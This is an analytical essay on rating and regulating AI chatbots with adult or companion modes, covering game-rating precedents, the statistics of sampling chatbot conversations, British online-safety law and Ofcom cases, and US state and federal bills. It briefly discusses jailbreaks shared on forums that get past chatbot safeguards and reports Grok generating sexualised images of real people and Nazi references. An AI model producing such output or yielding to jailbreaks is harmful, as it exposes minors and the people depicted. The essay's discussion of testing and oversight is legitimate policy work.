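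A better approach is to consider how hard the content is to reach. A mode in the settings menu is like a cheat code, which the ESRB's rules covered even before 2005. The company built the mode and knows what it is for, so it should have to disclose it and have it rated, even if only verified adults can open it. Anything a user can get with a plain request is part of the default. When Grok undressed people in photographs on X, users only had to ask, so that content was not locked.

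Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are the closest match to the Hot Coffee program, but the ESRB's rule that publishers must disclose hidden content or remove it doesn't transfer well to them. The sex scenes in *San Andreas* were already on the disc, so Rockstar could have deleted them, but a chatbot's weights hold no such scene. A company could train the model to be worse at writing one, but the model uses some of the same knowledge to discuss a novel or answer a medical question.

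The ESRB's concern about how widely the program had spread does apply to AI products. Parents learn very little about a product from a jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find. But if any 13-year-old can copy the prompt from a forum, the explicit content is almost as easy to reach as a menu item. A ratings board could test the default against widely shared jailbreaks and reopen the rating when a new one spreads. Companies that run the model on their own servers can often block a known prompt without recalling anything. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, though, its maker can't patch their copies, much as Rockstar couldn't change discs it had already sold.

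The FTC's approach may be easier to apply than a new rating rule. It requires a company's claims to match its product and sets no limit on how explicit the product may be. A company that advertised a chatbot as suitable for teenagers while knowing that it wrote sex scenes on request would seem to risk the same charge. A company that had honestly tested its safeguards and later learned of an obscure way around them would be in a much better position.

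### What a sample of conversations can establish

Game raters can work from footage of the most extreme scenes because the publisher knows which scenes those are. Nobody can collect a chatbot's most extreme scenes in advance, because the model writes new scenes in each conversation and adapts them to the user, sometimes using months of stored memories. A ratings board would therefore have to sample conversations and estimate how often the chatbot breaks its rules.

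The 3/*n* limit on a developer's clean test results applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations contain no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 clean conversations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1 percent. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to about 10,000 violations a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample can't establish that. To bring the limit down to 10 a day, reviewers would need about 3 million clean conversations.

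Only software could read that many, so its mistakes would affect the estimate. If an AI judge misses one violation in five and finds none in a sample of 3,000, the true rate could still be 0.125 percent, or 12,500 violations a day.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If 300 testers hold ten conversations each, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on how each tester writes, the sample gives little more information than 300 independent conversations would, and the limit rises to about 1 percent.

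The sample must also represent how people use the product. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations, or 100,000 a day, are long romantic exchanges, and that violations are most likely in these. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were clean, that would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 9.5 percent, or 9,500 a day in that group alone. If reviewers instead sampled 3,000 of these romantic conversations and found no violations, the upper limit for the group would fall to about 100 a day. The ESRB similarly asks for footage of a game's most extreme content instead of a typical hour of play.

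Collecting a representative sample raises a privacy problem, because the most realistic conversations come from real users, and the ones that matter most here are intimate. Using simulated users avoids this problem, but reviewers then have to assume that simulated users behave like real ones.

A random sample of ordinary conversations, however large, is little help in predicting what happens when someone tries to break the rules. A 15-year-old who wants explicit material may try 50 prompts in an evening, and their chance of getting it could be higher than the rate at which it appears in ordinary conversations. A board would need a separate test in which people try to defeat the safeguards.

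Rating single conversations can also miss some of the risks of companions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment developed over a month of chats, and a reviewer reading any one of them might have found nothing wrong. To rate that risk, a board would have to follow a sample of users over time, as in a clinical trial. That would cost far more than a content review and take months, by which time the company might have replaced the model.

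Any rating applies only to the version that reviewers tested, so updates can make it outdated. PEGI faces this problem with online games that keep changing, and as of June 2026 it planned to start reclassifying some existing games on October 1. A chatbot can change much faster, as Grok did in July 2025 when a few new lines in its prompt led it to make Nazi references. A chatbot's rating should therefore lapse whenever the company significantly changes the model or a persona's instructions, unless it repeats the tests.

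### Descriptors and a rating for each mode

Television networks rate each episode of a series separately, so one series can carry several ratings. A chatbot app could rate each of its modes separately too. The table illustrates this with an invented app and example ages.

| Mode | Age | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 13 | None |
| Sarcastic persona | 16 | Strong language, insults |
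| Explicit fiction | 18 | Explicit sexual text |
| Romantic companion | 18 | Romance, remembers the user, sends messages first |

A single rating for this app would have to be either 18, which would keep teenagers from the homework helper, or 13, which would leave their parents unaware of the companion. Separate ratings would also help adults. Someone who wants explicit stories could see that the fiction mode has no continuing character, and someone who knows they get attached easily could avoid the companion.

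Descriptors for relationships matter most, because an age label based on explicitness would not cover relationships. Game rating boards have recently faced a similar problem, since parents now worry less about violence than about how long their children play, whom they meet and what they spend.

PEGI responded in June 2026 by letting such features raise a game's age rating. The new criteria cover purchases, paid random items (loot boxes), pressure to keep returning and unrestricted communication (PEGI, 2026). A game that sells loot boxes now gets at least a 16. A game that rewards players for coming back every day gets at least a 7, and one that takes away something they have earned if they stay away gets a 12. PEGI reasons that young children don't understand being punished for an absence. AI companions that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye put similar pressure on them. A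 12 would seem too low for these companions, since losing a virtual sword is arguably milder than hurting a chatbot that claims to love you.

The ESRB decided not to follow PEGI in letting interactive features change a game's age category. It lists them beside the category instead, because a combined rating "could be confusing" for parents, as Wccftech's *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* reports. This worry is reasonable, since a parent can't tell from a 16 whether the game has gore or loot boxes. But a parent in a hurry may see only the number. PEGI chose the 16 even though academics had told it that there was no hard evidence that loot boxes caused harm.

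For AI companions, it may be best to use both content labels and age ratings. A label for romance and memory would tell parents and users what kind of product it is, and the features most likely to produce dependence would also raise its age rating. However, there is little evidence for any particular age, because the trials of warm chatbots mostly studied adults.

Rating boards can also reward safer design, but so far this has had little effect. Germany's board gives a lower age rating to games that turn off spending by default. According to Better Internet for Kids, only one game had done this in two years. A chatbot company might be just as reluctant to turn off its companion's romantic behavior by default to get a lower age rating.

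PEGI's rule on communication is a partial precedent for rating personas on how well they protect users. A game gets an 18 if players can contact one another with no muting, blocking, moderation or reporting. But if a persona stays in character while a user talks about suicide, the company should fix it before release instead of relying on an 18 rating, because adults need protection from that too.

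All of these labels also depend on parents reading them. PEGI surveyed 5,114 parents whose children play video games, and 79 percent recognized its age icons. Of those, half always followed the ratings when buying a game, and another quarter sometimes did. That is a good record for a voluntary label, but those parents were buying something, whereas a teenager can open a free chatbot without asking anyone. A quarter of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds didn't regulate their child's online interactions in games at all.

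### App stores

An app store is a chatbot's closest equivalent to a shop counter. Google Play relies on the IARC questionnaire, while Apple and the PC game store Steam don't use PEGI's system. Apple rates apps under its own age categories, which it changed in 2025 to 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+. It also told developers to include what an app's AI assistant or chatbot might produce when reporting how often sensitive content appears. The instruction is sensible, but developers can learn that frequency only by sampling, and Apple's rating starts from their answers.

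A single rating for a whole app can badly mislead parents. When xAI added Ani to Grok in July 2025, Apple's store listed the app as suitable for ages 12 and up. A parent who checked the label would not have known that the app included a character designed to flirt and undress. Rating each persona separately would have prevented this only if Apple had also required xAI to submit each new one.

Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. PEGI similarly requires reporting tools in online games. User reports can reveal problems that no questionnaire would, though a teenager who is enjoying a sexual roleplay has little reason to report it.

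Both stores also bar pornographic apps, much as American retailers refused to carry the AO version of *San Andreas*. An adult mode could therefore get a general assistant removed from the stores, which gives its developer a strong reason to leave the mode out of the app or describe it mildly. The developer can also offer the mode only on its website, where it doesn't need a store rating. A system that rated only apps would not have covered the sexual deepfakes on Grok's website.

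Game rating boards have not yet filled this gap. PEGI's four new categories contain nothing specific to AI characters, and the communication rule concerns contact between players. The ESRB has long attached a notice to online games saying that it does not rate online interactions, because it can't know in advance what players will say to one another. It also can't know what an AI character that generates its own lines will say, but the company chose the model, wrote the persona and can test both before release.

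## How British law treats opt-in adult chatbots

Ofcom enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the main British law on harmful material online. The Act has no category for chatbots, so it covers one only if it counts as a service where users share content with one another, a search service, or a service that publishes pornography. As a result, a company can let a chatbot in adult mode write explicit scenes without checking anyone's age, but it needs a "highly effective" age check if the chatbot reads the same scenes aloud. The government plans to close this gap for children but has not yet made the rules.

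### When the Act reaches a chatbot

A chatbot that talks privately with one person at a time is not what the Act calls a user-to-user service. It becomes part of one if people can share its replies with other users or talk to it in a group chat, according to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It also does if users can create characters and publish them for others to chat with, as they do on Character.AI. Ofcom treats whatever those characters write or draw as user-generated content, as if a person had posted it. The company then has to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and let people report it. If children are likely to use the service, the company has to do the same for content that is harmful to them.

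A chatbot counts as a search service if it can search more than one website or database. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers health questions with live results from advice sites and patient forums. Many general assistants now search the web, but Ofcom has been cautious about classifying them. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) describes ChatGPT as an AI search chatbot. A week later, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a gray area.

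The third route, Part 5 of the Act, matters most for adult modes. It applies to pornography that a company itself publishes or displays, including through its software. Section 79 expressly includes material that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if nobody else can see it and it disappears immediately. If the service has a significant number of British users or is aimed at them, the company must verify or estimate ages well enough that children can't normally encounter the material. It must also keep a written record of its methods and how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. These duties have applied since January 17, 2025.

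But section 79 leaves out anything that "consists only of text." Adding an emoji, or a GIF that isn't itself pornographic, makes no difference.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls completely outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. The same page describes the pornography duty as covering images, video and audio, so a private chatbot that only writes erotica seems to meet all three conditions.

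### The same scene as text, speech and pictures

Suppose a company offers British adults a private persona that produces explicit scenes between invented characters. The persona can't search the web, and users can't share its output.

If the persona produces only text, Part 5 does not require an age check, and neither of the other routes applies. OpenAI's shelved adult mode, planned as text-only, would have fit this exemption, which is in section 79. ChatGPT might still have had duties as a search service, and OpenAI intended to check ages anyway. For a site where users publish their own characters, the exemption doesn't settle what the site has to do about written erotica, because Part 3 of the Act, which governs user-to-user services, has its own definitions of content that is harmful to children.

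If the persona speaks, the company needs highly effective age assurance. According to Ofcom's open letter, the Part 5 duties cover pornography in image, video or audio form, and a spoken reply is no longer only text. The technical change may be tiny, perhaps a button that sends the finished reply to a speech program. If a blind user's own phone reads the text aloud, the duty presumably doesn't apply, because the company supplied only text. I don't know of any case that has tested this.

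The age check also applies to generated pictures. It would also apply to an animated companion like Grok's Ani if she undressed on screen, even if the conversation stayed in text.

The exemption is easy to defend for a short story on a website, but harder for an AI companion that replies. The NSPCC, a children's charity, gave the government an account based on a 13-year-old girl who had contacted its helpline. She had seen far more explicit material online, but roleplaying about sex with an AI character felt more real to her. One anonymized account is limited evidence, but it points to a weakness in a rule that depends on the material's format, regardless of whether the child is taking part.

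British law also restricts who can appear in the images an adult chatbot makes. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, created offenses of making or supplying tools designed to generate intimate images of people or child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that these offenses apply to companies as well as individuals. It was already a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to ask someone else to, and the Act makes this a "priority offense," which regulated services have to prevent as well as remove. An age check is enough for a mode that draws invented adults, but it doesn't legalize fake intimate images of real people.

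### Ofcom's case against Novi

Ofcom has opened one investigation into a companion chatbot over age checks, which it announced on January 15, 2026. The investigation concerns Novi Ltd, the company behind joi.com. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

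Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) raises concerns that Novi may not have used highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornography, and may not have carried out and recorded an assessment of whether children can access the service. Ofcom brought the case under sections 12 and 36, which apply to user-to-user services, and not under Part 5. This suggests that Ofcom sees Novi's joi.com partly as a place where users encounter one another's material. The case may therefore not clarify how the law treats a company's own private persona.

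Ofcom still listed the case as open in June 2026 and doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. The company could face fines like those Ofcom (2026) imposed on a pornography provider in September: £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information. That provider's site has since introduced age checks.

### The case against X

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on January 12, 2026, after reports that Grok was producing sexualized images there. Ofcom set out to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content and protected children from pornography.

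Ofcom reported a result from the second part of the case on October 14. In an update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), it said that some pornography behind X's age gate had remained accessible, only under specific conditions, to accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults. Ofcom said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X immediately made changes so that the gate consistently blocks accounts that haven't completed its age checks.

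Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, which it said would let it proceed more quickly. It has made no findings on whether X broke its duties to children and may return to that question if new information emerges. The case was still open in early December. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

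Ofcom found that some X accounts reached the material without going through the age gate. This fault had nothing to do with how well X could judge a person's age. A chatbot with an adult mode could fail in a similar way if, for instance, an explicit conversation stayed readable after the account had moved to the teen version.

The investigation concerns X, where people shared the images. *Non-consensual intimate images*, by JMW, another law firm, notes that Ofcom cannot investigate xAI, Grok's developer. That presumably refers to illegal images made in private on Grok's own app or website, since section 79 seems to require age checks for any pornographic pictures Grok generates there.

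### Companies that are hard to reach

Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) described several gaps in these powers to a House of Lords committee on behalf of Ofcom. Ofcom can start the court process only while a service is still breaking its duties. A site can therefore stop the process by blocking British visitors or going offline for a while, then reopen later. Ofcom can't get a blocking order solely because a company hasn't paid its fine, and it has particular trouble collecting fines from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. Griffiths suggested allowing orders in advance, orders for unpaid fines, and a new power for Ofcom to demand urgent action itself.

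A large AI company with British customers and offices has more reason to obey Ofcom than a small companion site abroad. Stricter rules could therefore move some refused users, including some children, to the services that Ofcom finds hardest to police. That is a reason to strengthen enforcement along with the rules, but I don't think it is a reason to abandon them.

### The plan for under-18s

On June 15, 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that it would ban social media companies from serving children under 16. The document also sets out a plan to bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualized content. Other chatbots could not offer children features that enable sexually explicit conversation or sexual roleplay.

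Adults would keep access to both. DSIT specifies that users of general-purpose chatbots would have to prove they are over 18 only to open the explicit features. This is close to an opt-in adult mode, where everyone can use the ordinary assistant and the explicit part requires a separate check.

The plan would apparently end the special treatment of text, at least for chatbots. DSIT describes romantic companion apps as unsafe for children because they can generate sexual content "in text, images, audio or video." If the final rules follow that description, a chatbot that writes an explicit scene will need an age check, even though a website that publishes the same scene as a story will not.

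DSIT relied partly on a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. Over 90 percent of parents supported a minimum age for chatbots and restrictions on their features. Among the young people, 66 percent supported the minimum age and 74 percent supported the restrictions. These figures somewhat overstate public agreement, because people worried about a subject are more likely to answer a consultation about it. They also measure support for protecting children, so they aren't evidence about whether adults should have the choice.

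The standard for proof of age is unsettled. Current law accepts age estimation if it is highly effective. DSIT expects many adults won't need to do anything new on social media, because a platform can infer their age from how long they have had an account. But for explicit chatbot features, DSIT uses the stronger word "prove." A company that relied on behavioral age prediction alone would be taking a risk, given the reported error rate of OpenAI's system.

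In July, DSIT published its full response to the consultation, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026). It added mandatory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots, to limit attachment and overuse. The length and frequency of the breaks are still to be worked out with experts. Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service will be exempt. DSIT also promised action on harmful mental health advice, which could include barring children from certain chatbots if other safeguards fail.

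The breaks may affect more companies than the rules on sex do. To impose them, even a company without an adult mode has to know which of its users are children.

### What is law and what is still a plan

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers the power to carry out the June plan. They can make regulations requiring online services to keep children away from a whole service or from particular features. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations.

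The first regulations will deal with social media, and the chatbot rules will come in a later set. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), which the culture department and DSIT updated in September, repeats that ministers will put the social media regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and that the changes should take effect in spring 2027. The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

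| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Age checks for pornographic images, video and audio that a company's own chatbot generates | In force since January 17, 2025 |
| Duty of user-to-user services to protect children from pornography | In force since July 25, 2025 |
| Offenses for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse images | Enacted April 29, 2026 |
| Illegal-content duties for chatbots that now fall outside the Act | Ministers have the power to impose them but need to make regulations |
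| No access for under-18s to sexual chatbots, and proof of age for explicit features elsewhere | Plan; regulations due before Parliament by June 2027 |
| Mandatory breaks for under-18s | Plan; regulations due before Parliament by July 2027 |

Ministers do not appear to have published draft regulations for either of the last two measures, and neither measure has a start date. A company that launched a private, text-only adult mode in Britain today would still have no duty under Part 5 to check ages.

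Law firms' accounts differ on whether the Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The House of Lords approved amendments to create such an offense in March 2026. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reported that the government was expected to oppose them because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes such an offense as part of the finished law, but Osborne Clarke's summary doesn't mention one. A company with a permissive mode should have this checked against the text of the Act.

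Another proposal could affect modes that generate pictures. On September 8, Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible for digital policy, told the House of Commons that the government would require apps used by children to prevent children from accessing or sharing nudity (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). She didn't mention chatbots, but a general assistant with teenage users and an adult image mode would seem to fit her description. The government was still exploring what legislation it would need.

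### Objections to the scope and the definitions

The June document gives two descriptions of the sexual chatbots that it would bar children from using. One chapter describes services that "primarily offer sexualised content," and another describes services whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. A site that writes one-off erotic stories, with no continuing character, fits the first description but probably not the second. Character.AI is hard to classify under either, because most of its popular characters have an intimate relationship with the user, but many users seem to want a story and the site filters explicit scenes.

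The wording on general assistants is harder to apply. In the foreword, the minister refers to features "specifically designed to enable" sexually explicit interaction, whereas the introduction covers any features that enable it. The narrower wording would not cover an assistant that has no adult mode but will write a sex scene if coaxed, because nobody designed a feature for this. Under the broader wording, the ordinary text box might count as such a feature, and the company would then have to check every user's age, which DSIT has said it doesn't want.

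The narrower wording would also have a worse effect by penalizing the more careful design. A company that built a clearly labeled adult mode would need an age check for it, while a competitor with a lax default and no labeled mode would not. DSIT could avoid this by also basing the regulations on what a child's account gets in response to a plain request, whatever the company calls its features. It can still do so because it has left the detailed definitions to the regulations.

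Other critics think the plan focuses on the wrong danger. In the consultation, 80 percent of respondents to the full survey saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and some groups asked for broader duties based on a chatbot's overall risk. Telecompaper reports that Ofcom found 9 percent of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. Under the plan, a 15-year-old could keep a companion chatbot that professes love every night, as long as it never became sexual and stopped for the required breaks. DSIT says it is still examining manipulative and persuasive features. Allowing such companions seems to me the most serious gap in the plan, given the trial evidence that warmth alone increases attachment in adults.

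*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues the opposite, that age checks and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. This general argument about chatbot policy has less force against the British plan, which would leave children with the ordinary assistant. It applies better to the possible bans over mental health advice, since some teenagers told the government that they valued a place to talk without being judged.

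Children will also get around some of the checks. DSIT cites a survey in which 32 percent of children admitted bypassing an age check, most often by typing a false birth date or borrowing someone's account. A stricter check would stop false birth dates but not borrowed accounts. The government has decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, though it may reconsider if they undermine the rules.

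Before Parliament passed the power over illegal content, Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considered already too prescriptive. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* objected to the breadth of the powers, which by the outlet's account would let ministers rewrite any part of the Act to deal with illegal material made by AI. That is a fair concern about how Britain makes its laws, but it has little bearing on lawful erotica.

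The power behind the June plan only lets ministers restrict what children can access, so they could not use it to forbid an adult mode for adults. British adults could still choose explicit fiction or a sexual companion, but they would have to prove their age, even for text that the law now lets anyone read.

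## How the United States, Australia, the European Union and China treat them

Adults in the United States, Australia and the European Union may generally use a chatbot that writes erotica about invented people or plays a romantic partner. These places differ mainly in which products need an age check, and many of their laws are poorly suited to a general assistant with an optional adult mode. China is stricter because its ban on obscene material also applies to adults.

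### Why American states may demand proof of age

The First Amendment protects sexual material that isn't obscene, so an American state can't forbid adults to read it. The dispute has been over whether a state can make them prove their age first. The answer depends largely on how closely a court examines the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains. Under strict scrutiny, the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that isn't substantially broader than necessary. Rational basis review requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate interest.

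For years, strict scrutiny kept such laws from taking effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal law against showing minors sexual material online was probably unconstitutional, partly because filtering software might protect children with less burden on adults. Texas passed a new law, H.B. 1181, in 2023. It applies to companies that knowingly and intentionally publish a website on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove that they are at least 18, through government identification or a commercial method that relies on transaction data. The state attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the site as a result.

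A pornography trade association, several site operators and a performer sued. The district judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, but an appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the block. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test between those two, intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law 6–3.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, even though adults have a right to it, and may therefore require proof of age, as with alcohol sales. He concluded that adults have no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is only incidental. He also feared that applying strict scrutiny, which almost no law survives, would endanger the largely undisputed age checks in physical shops.

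Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the Texas law's burden on speech was not incidental, because the law applies to sites based on how much sexual expression they contain. She pointed out that adults have to give site operators information about themselves and their viewing habits, which the operators might sell or lose to hackers. She thought the law might well pass strict scrutiny, but she wanted the state to prove that it had no less restrictive option.

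After *Paxton*, a state could probably require an age check for an explicit chatbot mode, but it is much less clear that it could require one for a companion that never becomes sexual. The Congressional Research Service notes that obscenity is so far the only category of speech in which the Court has let legislatures draw different lines for adults and minors. In *Brown*, the Court refused to let a state do so for violent video games. A state could respond that it is regulating how a product behaves, not what anyone says. The courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

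### One-third of what?

By January 2026, 25 US states had active age-verification laws for sexual material, according to Liu and Scheffler. 404 Media reports that most states copied Louisiana's law or modeled theirs on it, and that most of the laws apply only to sites where sexual material makes up more than about a third of the content. This threshold was meant to limit the burden to porn sites, but it could exempt a very large amount of chatbot erotica.

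Suppose a general assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and 2 percent of them take place in its adult mode. Those 200,000 sexual conversations a day would still be far below the one-third share that triggers age checks. A small website with 100 stories, 40 of them explicit enough to count, would need to check its visitors' ages.

This calculation also depends on deciding what content to count, and a chatbot, unlike a porn site, has none until a user writes to it. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) concludes that percentage thresholds are meaningless for such products. A court could reach opposite answers depending on whether it counted everything the model wrote last month or everything it wrote for one user. It would also have to decide whether a company "publishes" a reply that only one person sees.

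The threshold also gives companies an incentive to build an adult mode into a general assistant, where minors are much more likely to be. The law plainly applies to a separate website for the adult mode, because nearly everything there is sexual, but the company may escape the duty if it puts the same mode in an assistant that also does homework.

Wyoming and South Dakota have closed the loophole, perhaps without having chatbots in mind, by dropping the one-third clause. 404 Media criticizes this change for extending the burden of age checks to a huge number of sites. A state could avoid that by applying the requirement to a feature instead of a whole site, so that an assistant would have to check ages only when someone tried to open its adult mode. *Paxton* seems to allow this, since such a law would burden less speech than one that required age checks for the whole assistant.

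Where these laws do apply, they can be stricter than Britain's current rules. The Texas definition includes material that "describes" sex acts, so a text-only mode is not automatically exempt. Texas law also requires identification or transaction data, so a company could not rely on guessing a user's age from their behavior. Liu and Scheffler found that 18 states forbid keeping personal information once the check is over and another five forbid keeping it at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy requirement.

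Some evidence suggests that such laws lead people to avoid them. Tech Policy Press cites research showing that after Louisiana and other states began requiring checks, some users hid their location with VPNs and others went to sites that ignored the law. This is a real drawback, but it's hard to weigh without knowing how many of these users were children, and how many other children gave up.

### California's companion law

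The California Governor's Office announced SB 243 in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), and the law has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can give humanlike responses, meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose, many general-purpose models fall under it, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

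California's SB 243 leaves adults free to choose a persona but requires some protections whichever one they choose. The company must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. OpenAI and Anthropic say they provide these protections voluntarily.

Minors get additional protection. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the existing duties as telling minors that they are talking to AI, reminding them of this and to take breaks, and preventing sexually explicit material. The statute is narrower on the last point, requiring reasonable measures against explicit *visual* material and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written love scene between two fictional characters may fall outside both,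 leaving a gap for text much like the British one.

The larger weakness is that these duties apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor. SB 243 doesn't require companies to find out, so one that never checks may have fewer duties to children than one that does. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, should reduce this problem by requiring app stores to send developers a signal of the user's age. ZwillGen expects this signal to become one of the main ways companies learn when the protections apply. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

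California considered going further in 2025 with AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could meet demanding safety conditions. Newsom vetoed it, saying it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools. The legislature tried again in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which was on Newsom's desk on September 3, according to *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (Daily Journal, 2026). A week later he signed a group of children's online safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Like SB 243, these laws aim to protect children, not to judge what adults may choose.

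### The other states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Most will probably fail, but a late-August edition by Gluck and Fryc (2026) already listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Some of these laws concern therapy chatbots or toys and have little to do with permissive modes.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all the state laws on companion chatbots require a protocol for suicidal users and reminders that the chatbot is AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, while California and three other states require them only for minors. An adult in Denver with a devoted boyfriend persona will therefore see regular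 notices that the boyfriend isn't human. If the app shows them outside the conversation, the character doesn't have to break role.

Most of these laws also require companies to take reasonable measures to shield minors from behavior such as explicit content, romantic interaction, emotional manipulation and claims to be human or sentient. This list suits AI companions better than a rule about pornography alone.

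The states disagree about how a company should identify minors. Some require it to estimate or verify age. Others apply the rules once it knows or should know that a user is underage. A third group, according to MultiState, applies some restrictions to all users so that nobody has to verify their age. That approach protects privacy, and it makes sense for a ban on emotional manipulation because few adults would choose to be manipulated. But a state that applied it to explicit content would take away adults' choice, and the law would be vulnerable in court, because *Paxton* let states check adults' ages on the understanding that adults could still get the material.

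New York may go further than most. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the legislature passed S 9051 in June. The bill would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. The governor had not signed it by late August.

Much of the lobbying is over definitions. Many state laws exempt virtual assistants, customer service tools and characters in video games. Exempting an assistant that sets timers is reasonable, but the same exemption could cover one that offers an optional girlfriend persona. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Exempting functions would be safer than exempting products, because a homework helper could then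 be exempt only until its maker added a romantic mode.

### What Congress has proposed

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would change permissive modes more than any other federal bill. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it.

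Under Hawley's substitute text, adults could still use AI companions but would have to verify their age with more than a typed-in birth date. Minors could not use companions at all. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, restore each one only after its owner passed a check, and repeat the checks periodically. The freeze would give companies a strong reason to prepare, but for some adults it could resemble Replika's sudden changes in 2023, because someone without a usable ID might lose access overnight to a companion they had used for years.

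The bill defines a companion broadly, including any chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction with the user and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user." Grok's Ani clearly fits. An ordinary assistant that comforts someone after a breakup might fit too, and its maker would then have to verify all its users or make it noticeably colder. A sarcastic style preset probably doesn't fit, unless it comes with a persistent character that presents itself as a social being.

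A separate part of the bill applies to all chatbots except narrow ones such as customer service tools. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offense if it offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot describes sexual conduct to minors in an erotic way. This provision covers text and has no one-third threshold. An adult mode that only wrote stories might not count as a companion, so the explicit duty to verify ages might not apply to it. But few companies would risk the fine by skipping age checks.

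The bill would also turn one default that users can change into a fixed rule. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI, and it could not claim to be human when asked. Under OpenAI's rules, an adult can set up a story and ask the model to play a character who claims to be human. The bill has no explicit exception for this. Its drafters could add one for fiction the user requests and keep the rule for sincere questions.

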